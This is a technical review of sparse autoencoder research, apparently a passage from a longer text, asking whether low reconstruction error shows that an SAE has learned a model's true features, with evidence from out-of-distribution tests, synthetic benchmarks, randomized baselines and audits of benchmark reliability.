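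SAEs trained on a base model seem to reconstruct the chat model's activations reasonably well. *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, by Connor Kissane and colleagues, reported this in 2024, and the *Gemma Scope* report by Lieberum and colleagues confirmed it for Gemma 2 9B. Upadhyaya and Sikdar relied on both findings when they applied SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B directly to its chat version at all 42 layers.

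However, in another 2024 study, which O'Neill and colleagues cite, Kissane and colleagues looked for latents related to refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests. They found such latents in SAEs trained on chat data but not in SAEs trained on pretraining data. The two findings are compatible, because a direction that matters on a small fraction of tokens barely affects the average error, even though it could be what a researcher studying refusal needs.

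Token position matters too. Upadhyaya and Sikdar put each prompt into a chat template and analyse only the activation at its last token. A low average error over every token in a passage doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction at that position. The relevant check would measure the error at the last token separately for each language.

### Longer passages than in training

An SAE can also fail on text from its own training source if the passages are longer than those it was trained on. One experiment tested openly released GPT-2 small SAEs that had been trained on 128-token passages from OpenWebText. The researchers ran the model on 1,024-token passages from the same dataset and measured the SAEs' performance at each position.

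The squared error, L0 and the rise in the model's prediction loss showed nothing unusual up to position 128, but all three increased sharply after it. Reconstruction deteriorated most in early layers, while late layers held up until about position 200. The activation vectors were very slightly shorter at late positions, so unusual length can't explain the failure.

The error is more likely to come from information about position in the model's activations, which the encoder never learned to handle past 128 tokens, than from missing concepts. Missing concepts are unlikely because the text came from the same source as the training data. They also wouldn't obviously explain the rise in L0, since a lack of latents for some concepts is no clear reason for many more of the existing latents to fire. Position probably accounts for most of the error at the first layer, where the activation is little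 more than a token's embedding plus a position vector. In later layers, the position vector is a much smaller part of the activation, and the cause is less clear.

In the Children's Book Test, the model reads 20 sentences and fills in a missing word in the next one. GPT-2 small got 41.9% of 1,000 such questions right. When the researchers replaced activations in an early layer with reconstructions, its accuracy fell to about zero. When they did this in later layers, it kept about two-thirds of its original accuracy. On Lambada, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, replacing activations did little damage in early layers and more in late ones. An average over layers and tests would have hidden these differences.

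This failure may also explain the earlier disagreement over GPT-2, in which two researchers got different prediction losses until both used 128-token passages. A held-out test can't detect the failure if its passages are the same length as those used in training.

### Unusually large activations

Many SAE training runs leave out the massive activation at the start of each sequence, so it is a convenient test of data the SAE has never seen. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, chanind-goodfire used this activation to find out how much numerical precision SAE training needs.

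The SAEs read layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B. They weren't trained on activations at the start of a sequence, which were 13.7 times as long as ordinary ones in Gemma and 54.8 times as long in Qwen. For SAEs trained at full precision on Gemma, the error on these tokens was 2.77 times the error on ordinary tokens with 32,768 latents and 17.34 times with 131,072 latents.

How serious these ratios are depends on whether the error is measured relative to the activation's length. A Gemma activation at the start of a sequence has about 188 times the squared length of an ordinary one. If the figures are raw squared distances, an error 2.77 times as large would be a smaller share of the activation than usual. The increase with width is a concern either way.

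Two SAEs with almost the same error on their training source can have very different errors outside it, and the clearest example is the effect of numerical precision. During training, the optimizer keeps running averages for every weight, which it uses to update that weight. Storing these averages in 8 bits instead of 32 lowered explained variance on ordinary tokens only slightly, from 0.815 to 0.806. On the sequence-start tokens that training had excluded, however, the error was 23.5 times as high as with full precision. Rounding the averages up or down at random, instead of always to the nearest value, reduced this to 2.1 times.

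More training didn't help either. Among SAEs with 32,768 latents and 8-bit averages, the ratio of sequence-start error to ordinary error rose from 8 after 114 million tokens to 147 after 909 million. With 524,288 latents, the ratio reached 5,508 at 455 million tokens, then fell to 2,286 at 909 million. Over the same range, scores on a standard test of whether latents could identify known concepts hardly changed.

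Fixed thresholds may be part of the reason. Suppose an ordinary activation gives a latent a value of 0.3, below its threshold of 2, so the latent stays off. If we ignore biases, an activation 13.7 times as long in the same direction gives a value of about 4.1, and the latent fires. Many weak matches that the threshold normally removes could enter the reconstruction this way.

chanind-goodfire also tested a class of excluded tokens whose activations are shorter than ordinary ones. There, the error at every level of precision was between 0.94 and 1.24 times the full-precision error, from which the post concludes that novelty alone breaks nothing. That is true of the damage from low precision. The comparison is between SAEs, however, so it doesn't show that the full-precision SAE reconstructed those tokens well in the first place.

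### Images

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the ImageNet photo collection and tested how well they reconstructed other images. Some test sets closely resembled ImageNet, while others, such as close-ups of textures, differed more. The study covered three vision models, three SAE designs, widths of 8, 16 and 32 times the activation's length, and a wide range of sparsity settings.

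The error on unfamiliar images fell as more latents fired, and it fell similarly across all designs and widths. TopK SAEs did well. Researchers see the same trade-off on familiar data.

Of the vision models compared, ResNet had learned only from ImageNet, while DINOv2 and CLIP had learned more general representations. Olson and colleagues found that ResNet's activations were so specific to ImageNet that reconstructing them was trivial. Low error on unfamiliar images can therefore reflect a limitation of the model under study. If the model represents every image in terms of the few categories it learned, its activations vary little and almost any SAE can reconstruct them. The reference SAE would also have a low error in this case, which would show that the original SAE's low error is mostly due to easy data.

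### Reconstruction error as a warning sign

If unfamiliar data tends to raise the error, a monitor could detect it by computing the error for each input and raising an alarm when it is too high. The results for text suggest that this would work for some shifts and fail for others.

If the FVU of individual documents were normally distributed around each source's average for the Qwen SAE of Koriagin and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every source, a random Russian document would have a higher FVU than a random general web page more than 99.9% of the time. The figure would be about 98% for a chemistry document and only about 64% for a UN debate. Yet the SAE's error on the debates was about twice that of the fine-tuned SAE.

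High reconstruction error is evidence that an input is unlike the training data, though noise or a massive activation can also cause it. Low error is much weaker evidence that an input is familiar, since an unfamiliar input may also be easy to reconstruct. An SAE with a very high L0 would be useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs because it could reconstruct nearly any input accurately.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a detector from the latents instead. Their method, SAID, has four steps:

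1. Train a TopK SAE on each of several layers of an image classifier, using the classifier's own training images.
2. For every class and layer, average the latent values over the training images in that class.
3. For a new image, find the class that the classifier predicts, and compute the cosine similarity between the image's latent values and that class's average at each layer.
4. Average the similarities over layers, and flag the image if the result is below a threshold.

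These SAEs are trained with a reconstruction loss, but the detector uses only their encoders. It checks for unusual combinations of latents, which can occur even when reconstruction is accurate.

Karmacharya and colleagues scored detectors on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For a vision transformer, SAID averaged 92.4 on image sets with unfamiliar content, compared with 89.4 for the best of seven other methods. For ResNet-50, the lead was only 89.6 to 89.3. The averages include some very easy cases, such as handwritten digits, on which SAID scored 98.6 with the vision transformer. On SSB-Hard, a set chosen to resemble ImageNet, it scored 72.6. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 84% of the SSB-Hard images. Latents may therefore carry a better signal than a classifier's final outputs, but subtle shifts remain hard to detect.

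### Whether latents keep their meaning

Reconstruction error alone doesn't show whether latents keep their meaning on unfamiliar data. One test is to train a simple classifier on latents from familiar data, then test it on latents from unfamiliar data. If a latent stands for dogs in photographs but something else in paintings, a classifier that relies on it will make mistakes.

Olson and colleagues did this with image sets that use ImageNet's labels. For each vision model, they used ordinary ImageNet photos to train one linear classifier on the model's activations and another on its SAE's latents. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly.

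| Test images | DINOv2 activations | DINOv2 latents | CLIP activations | CLIP latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photos | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| New photos | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Deliberately difficult photos | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 |

The latents transferred to new photos and sketches at least as well as the activations did, but on paintings, cartoons and sculptures the DINOv2 latents were almost 9 percentage points worse. Some latents may respond differently to art, or the SAE may have lost information that matters only for art. The classifier results can't distinguish between these explanations. The small gains elsewhere are also uncertain, because Olson and colleagues think more careful tuning might have improved the classifiers trained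 on activations.

Cho and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE latents using four text datasets, for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. SAEs trained on text the model had generated did best in 12 of 18 comparisons. This shows that their latents preserve useful information, but not that a label assigned to a latent on other text would still be correct. The classifiers were trained on the new data, so they could learn whatever the latents stood for there.

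They also ran a cruder check for latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in randomly generated sequences. Such a latent is probably not detecting a specific concept, even if its label names one. In five of seven models, SAEs trained on the model's own text had fewer of these latents than SAEs trained on web text. However, the check only covers behaviour on random sequences, so a latent could pass it and still have different meanings in English and Russian.

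The most direct evidence comes from Karmacharya and colleagues, who had a vision-language model label each latent from the 25 training images that activated it most. They checked whether the labels of the latents active on a new image fitted what the image showed. The fit was generally better for familiar images than for images with new content or for distorted versions of familiar ones, so someone relying on the labels would be misled more often on unfamiliar images. The SAE may not be at fault, because the classifier may have misrepresented the image. If the classifier represents a carpet as fur, a latent for fur should fire, and its label will correctly describe the classifier's representation even though it doesn't fit the image.

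## Whether low held-out error shows that the right features were found

A held-out test can show that an SAE's low error depends on peculiarities of its training sample, but it can't show that the SAE learned the wrong directions, because a dictionary whose directions mix features may reconstruct new samples as well as old ones. For a given encoder and L0, the held-out loss estimates a dictionary's expected error on the data distribution. If a wrong dictionary has a lower expected error than the correct one, collecting more held-out data makes it more likely that the wrong dictionary will have the lower held-out loss.

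The rotated dictionary in an earlier section, whose latents each responded to both Korean text and legal citations, had the same reconstruction error as the correct one. If an SAE is allowed too few latents per input, a wrong dictionary can have lower error than the correct one.

### A mixed latent that beats the correct one

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, work through an example with two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a strength of 1 when present. Only the first feature is present on 40% of inputs, both are present on 40%, and neither is present on 20%. The features are positively correlated. An input contains 1.2 features on average, but the SAE is allowed only one active latent per input.

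| Dictionary | Error when only the first feature is present | Error when both are present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), the correct one | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| (0.83, 0.55) and (0, 1) | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.154 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are from the paper. The correct dictionary can represent only one feature when both are present, so it loses the other completely. Tilting the first latent towards the second feature increases the error a little on some inputs and reduces it a lot on others. The dictionary in the third row is outside the family that the paper considers, and it reconstructs every input perfectly. But its first latent switches off whenever the second feature appears, which is the same failure as the "mammal" latent that ignores pigs.

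These averages are expected errors, so there is no generalisation gap. On 10,000 new inputs, the correct dictionary would have an error of about 0.40 (± 0.005), which would again be the higher of the two. If two latents could be active at once, the correct dictionary would also have zero error.

The same pressure exists with any number of features. Suppose that latent *i* fires, that feature *j* is also present, and that latent *j* just misses the cut. Tilting latent *i* by a small amount ε towards feature *j* changes the squared error from $m_j^2$ to

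$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2},$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. If both strengths are 1 and ε is 0.1, the error falls from 1 to 0.80. On inputs where feature *j* is absent, the tilt adds an error of only about 0.01. The saving is proportional to ε and the cost to ε², so a small enough tilt always pays. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the loss, so training that starts there will move away.

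The proof assumes perpendicular features and an encoder that is the transpose of the decoder, and it requires only that *some* inputs have more than *k* active features. Read literally, it therefore applies to a TopK SAE whose *k* equals the average number of active features, since some inputs will have more than average. However, the tilt might be too small to matter in that case.

In simulations, the mixing was substantial. One simulation used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. BatchTopK SAEs learned the features exactly at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, while at an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. The researchers then built an SAE with exactly the right directions, limited it to an L0 of 5, and compared it with the SAE trained at that L0 on 100,000 samples. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared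 with 4.88 for the correct one. At every L0 below 11, a researcher using a sparsity–reconstruction frontier would have rejected the correct SAE.

In another simulation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution for five features, but with an L0 of 1.8 instead of the true value of 2. Training corrupted the latents, which picked up a positive component of a feature that tended to occur with their own, or a negative component of one that tended not to. The proof explains only the positive components. An SAE that started with too low an L0 didn't fully recover when L0 was later raised, but one that started with too high an L0 did recover.

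Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but the similarity between an SAE's decoder directions may indicate when its L0 is wrong. Latents that share a mixed-in feature point in more similar directions, which raises the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. In the 50-feature simulation, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best at around that L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 probing tasks, in which a simple classifier recognizes a concept from a few latents.

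If the right L0 is about 200, most public SAEs are too sparse, including Gemma 3 SAEs with the L0 of 30 to 60 that Google recommends. But the evidence for a specific number is weak. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and its lowest point was far from 200. The researchers trust the measure more for ruling out a bad L0 than for finding the best one.

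### Synthetic data with a known answer

An SAE can also miss the features even when its L0 and width are exactly right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. It compares TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. In a Matryoshka SAE, nested portions of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation.

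When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (3 in 3,200 for BatchTopK, as mentioned earlier). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. The paper suggests that TopK's stricter limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions during training.

In the second version, some features were present on about one input in 16 and others on about one in 300,000, which is closer to how latents fire in practice. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

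Those percentages count every feature equally, however rare. With the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 9% of features make up about 59% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% make up almost 99%. The three weaker designs therefore had a matching latent for perhaps half the occurrences, and TopK for nearly all of them. Counted this way, the weaker designs did better than the percentages suggest, but explained variance looks like a worse measure, because it was about the same for them as for TopK.

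Real activations differ from this data in ways that could make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic. The features in this data occur independently, while real features are correlated. The paper argues that correlations would only make recovery harder, so a design that fails on this data should not be expected to succeed on real activations.

But in the simple synthetic case, absent features are unusually easy to mistake for present ones. If every feature has strength 1, the dot product between an activation and the direction of an absent feature has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features will then look stronger than the average present feature, while only 20 features are present. The same calculation for the SAEs that the paper trains on Gemma 2 2B, with 160 latents active out of 73,728 in 2,304 dimensions, gives about 5 such absent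 features, compared with 160 present ones. Choosing the active features is much harder in the synthetic data, so a failure there doesn't imply the same failure on Gemma. TopK's success shows that the task was possible, at least when features were equally common.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also reports results on SynthSAEBench, a public set of synthetic activations whose features are correlated and form hierarchies. Recovery here means the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

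| Design | *k* | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.773 | 0.309 |
| TopK | 100 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

These figures confirm, as the paper says, that an SAE can have high explained variance and still have poor recovery. One SAE had an explained variance of 0.89, which looks good, but its recovery was only about 0.5. But the table also supports using reconstruction to rank SAEs. At *k* = 20, ranking by explained variance gives exactly the same order as ranking by recovery. At *k* = 100, the two rankings differ only in the order of two designs that are almost tied on both measures.

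Reconstruction was a good way to rank the SAEs on SynthSAEBench, but it did not distinguish between them in the paper's own data with varying frequencies. In both cases, a high explained variance did not mean that the SAE had found most of the features.

### Partly random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones on real language models, whose true features are unknown. If a handicapped SAE gets the same score on a test as an ordinary one, the ordinary SAE's score is not evidence that training found the right features.

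Three SAE variants restrict what training can change. A Frozen Decoder SAE keeps its random decoder directions throughout training and learns only the rest. A Frozen Encoder SAE keeps its random encoder directions instead, so training can change a latent's threshold but not the direction it responds to. A Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE can adjust its random decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

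The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best latent for a concept, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing measures whether swapping latent values can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
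|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In a fourth test, one language model described a latent from text that activates it, and another used the description to predict where else the latent would fire. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the Soft-Frozen one 0.87.

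The paper's headline comparison is between the full SAE and the best handicapped SAE for each test. The handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 against the full SAE's 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single handicapped SAE matched the full SAE on all three. The interpretability and editing scores come from the Soft-Frozen SAE, which was 0.06 behind on probing. The Frozen Decoder SAE was close on probing but far behind on editing.

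The constraints also leave a lot of room for learning. A Soft-Frozen latent can keep its 0.8 cosine similarity with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a learned direction, far above the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The paper correctly calculates that such a latent has essentially no chance of reaching 0.8 similarity with a given feature, but that is a demanding threshold. When the limit was tightened to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31 with a learned direction, the probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. These small losses support the paper's case better than the original comparison does.

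With either decoder handicap, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, and the interpretability and probing tests measure only when latents fire. A good score could therefore reflect real learning by the encoder, but it would not show that the latent's decoder direction is a feature of the model. People who use SAEs to steer or edit a model rely on that direction.

Reconstruction was the most sensitive of the measures. The Soft-Frozen SAE left about 45% more variance unexplained than the full one, and the Frozen Decoder SAE nearly three times as much. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the full SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, compared with 21 of 30 for probing and 20 for editing. Random directions therefore do increase an SAE's error, but a reader couldn't tell from the Soft-Frozen SAE's explained variance of 0.785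 alone that its decoder had to stay so close to them.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs with *k* = 32 on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, while others were entirely random.

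A control experiment used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the word "Paris" never had the same vector twice.

The SAEs for random networks generally scored much closer to those for the trained model than to those for the control, which was often far worse, on both explained variance and the cosine similarity of the reconstructions. Interpretability scores followed the same pattern, especially for larger models. In the smallest model, the trained version still had a visible advantage, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues for one-layer networks. Heap and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with SAEs trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million and got similar results.

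A random network's activations can be easy to reconstruct because text is repetitive. The same token always enters the network as the same vector, and random layers transform that vector without removing the information about which token it is. At the first layer, an SAE with one latent for each token in the vocabulary could reconstruct every token's vector exactly with *k* = 1. The SAEs for Pythia-6.9B had about 262,000 latents, roughly five times the size of the model's vocabulary. Held-out text contains the same tokens, so held-out error would also be low.

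The latents themselves did differ. Those from random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, and this changed little with depth. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represented something more abstract. Heap and colleagues measured this variety by how evenly a latent's activity was spread across tokens, which they admit is only a rough guide to abstractness.

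These results show that low error, even with interpretable latents, is not evidence that an SAE has found anything the model *learned*. The SAEs may still have found the right features, because if token identity is all that a random network's activations contain, a latent for each token describes them correctly.

### Whether separate runs agree

If training reliably found the model's features, two SAEs trained from different random starting points should learn much the same dictionary. Researchers measure how similar the dictionaries are by matching each latent in one SAE to the most similar direction in the other and averaging the cosine similarities.

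*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, ICML 2026) tracked this agreement over the course of training, first on a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, with activations of 128 numbers. The reconstruction loss had settled by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data). At that point, dictionaries from different runs agreed no better than random ones would. For TopK SAEs, agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries.

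Stopping training when the loss flattened would have produced an SAE with good reconstruction but an essentially arbitrary dictionary. Checking held-out loss might not have prevented this, since it can flatten just as early.

The random baseline matters because large dictionaries always contain some similar pairs by chance. In this experiment the baseline was about 0.30, so an agreement of 0.30 was no better than chance. Liu found the same separation of timescales in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. At layer 21 of the largest, dictionaries of different sizes all reached agreement of 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline with enough training. These ratios can't be compared directly with the 2.44 for the small transformer, because chance similarity is lower in a space with more dimensions.

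*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found something similar within a single training run of a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance reached 0.86 by the end of training, but it was already 0.80 after 5% of training, when most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. Most of the reduction in error by then had come from learning to combine those directions.

Agreement between runs can also be misleading. Liu found that resetting dead latents raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of SAEs trained without resets. Two runs can also learn the same wrong features. In the two-feature example above, every successful run would learn the same mixed dictionary, because it minimizes the loss. Conversely, two SAEs that are too narrow to cover all of a model's features might have low agreement because each finds a different subset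 of the real ones. Low agreement is still a good reason not to treat one run's dictionary as the definitive list of features.

### Whether lower error predicts better scores elsewhere

Reconstruction error would still be a useful proxy if SAEs with lower error usually did better on other tests. Whether they do depends largely on what lowered the error.

Gao and colleagues' other tests usually improved when they widened the dictionary, but their latents became less interpretable when *k* was very high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise found that probing scores peaked at an L0 of around 200. At high L0, JumpReLU SAEs scored much better on probing than BatchTopK SAEs, possibly because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold.

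Across SAE designs, lower reconstruction loss sometimes accompanies better features and sometimes worse ones. *Tree SAE* reports that its design has lower reconstruction loss than TopK and better results on hierarchies of features. But in the same comparison, MP-SAE, which picks its latents one after another, had the best reconstruction and the least interpretable latents. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than other designs on standard measures such as reconstruction, but substantially better on tests of whether separate concepts have separate latents.

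Some latents help reconstruction without having a recognizable meaning. *Tree SAE* describes one that fires on about 20% of tokens and points roughly along the direction in which the activations vary most. The paper reports finding no interpretation for it from the tokens that activate it. A latent like this can remove a lot of squared error because much of the variance lies along its direction.

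These comparisons are only as reliable as the tests they use, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a May 2026 audit of *SAEBench*, casts doubt on several of those tests. David Chanin ran the tests five times on the same unchanged SAE with different random seeds. The spread in scores shows how far apart two SAEs must score in single runs for the difference to be meaningful.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
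|---|---|---|
| Causal editing (overall score) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents most important for recognizing one concept and checks whether the model can still recognize others. With 50 latents removed, almost any difference between two SAEs could be noise. The five-dataset version of probing is also too noisy for a single run to separate the fully trained SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* from the Frozen Decoder SAE, since they differed by only 0.029. That paper averaged three training runs and still found no significant difference.

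Repeating a test on one SAE does not measure the variation between training runs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the fully trained SAE's editing score had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across three runs, more than ten times the reliable difference in the table.

The audit also trained 12 very similar Matryoshka SAEs, covering four variants with three random starts each. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the variants from noise. Four were reconstruction measures, and the other three were the overall editing score and two versions of the larger probing test. On several of the remaining measures, a different variant scored best with each random start.

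Noise of this kind weakens any correlation with reconstruction error. If only a quarter of the variation in a test's scores comes from real differences between SAEs, even a perfect linear relationship between those differences and error would produce a correlation of 0.5. A weak correlation between error and another score may therefore reflect noise in that score more than a weak underlying relationship. The noise also makes some of the evidence against reconstruction error shaky, including the finding in favour of Matryoshka SAEs, which relies partly on Targeted Probe Perturbation.

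Reconstruction error can be stable without being a valid measure of whether the right features were found. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* points out that an arbitrary function of the latents could be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

The audit's criteria are open to a similar objection. It counts a test as faulty if scores decline during training, which assumes that training improves an SAE. Scores on Targeted Probe Perturbation and a related test, Spurious Correlation Removal, both declined when the tests removed 500 latents. But the SAEs had *k* set to 50 or 100 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had put the right L0 at 200 or more. By their argument, training at such a low *k* rewards mixed latents, so scores on a good test might decline too. However, the audit has separate evidence against Spurious Correlation Removal, whose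 scores on synthetic data with known features became negatively correlated with true quality when it removed many latents.

### What can be said for low error

Theory offers some support for the idea that reconstruction and sparsity together identify the right features. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that, under certain conditions, enough samples guarantee a sparse dictionary that is unique up to the order and scaling of its directions. This rules out the rotated dictionary from earlier, which reconstructs everything but needs more latents.

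The guarantee applies to the solution itself, and the paper leaves open when dictionary-learning algorithms will converge on it. The theorem also assumes that the data are sparse sums of fixed directions, whereas SAEs on language models usually leave a substantial part of the variance unexplained. It does not cover cases where L0 is too low for the number of features present.

Classical conditions for uniqueness can be very demanding. One well-known result, by Donoho and Elad, guarantees a unique sparse description if the number of active features is below

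$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest pair has a similarity of about 0.5, so the limit is about 1.5. The guarantee covers inputs with a single active feature, while the synthetic data had 20. TopK recovered nearly all the equally common features anyway, so these conditions are sufficient without being necessary. They can't reassure anyone about a particular SAE for a real model.

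In practice, reconstruction error is most useful for rejecting SAEs. The SAEs with fully frozen random components reconstructed much worse than trained ones, and the control in the random-network experiments generally did even worse. An SAE that reconstructs far worse than others with the same layer, width and L0 has usually failed in some way.

One exception is the 50-feature simulation with an L0 of 5, where the perfect dictionary had 79% more error than the mixed one. It would have been fair to reject the perfect dictionary as a description of the activations, since five latents cannot represent 11 features, but a mistake to reject its directions, as raising L0 to 11 would have shown.

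Lower error is also fairly good evidence when two SAEs differ in little else. On SynthSAEBench, SAEs with lower error almost always had better recovery at the same *k*. Lower error is much weaker evidence if L0 is too low for the data, if the designs lower the error in different ways, or if the features vary so much in frequency that a few common ones dominate the average. An L0 that is too low is the hardest of these problems to rule out, because the true L0 of a language model is unknown and any two SAEs with the same L0 could both be too sparse.

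*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends that researchers who claim a new design finds better features also train the three handicapped versions on the same data with the same settings, run every test on all of them, and repeat the training with several random seeds where possible. They can then compare a reconstruction score of 0.85, for example, with the scores of SAEs whose directions or firing patterns are partly random. The size of the difference on each test matters more than the score itself.
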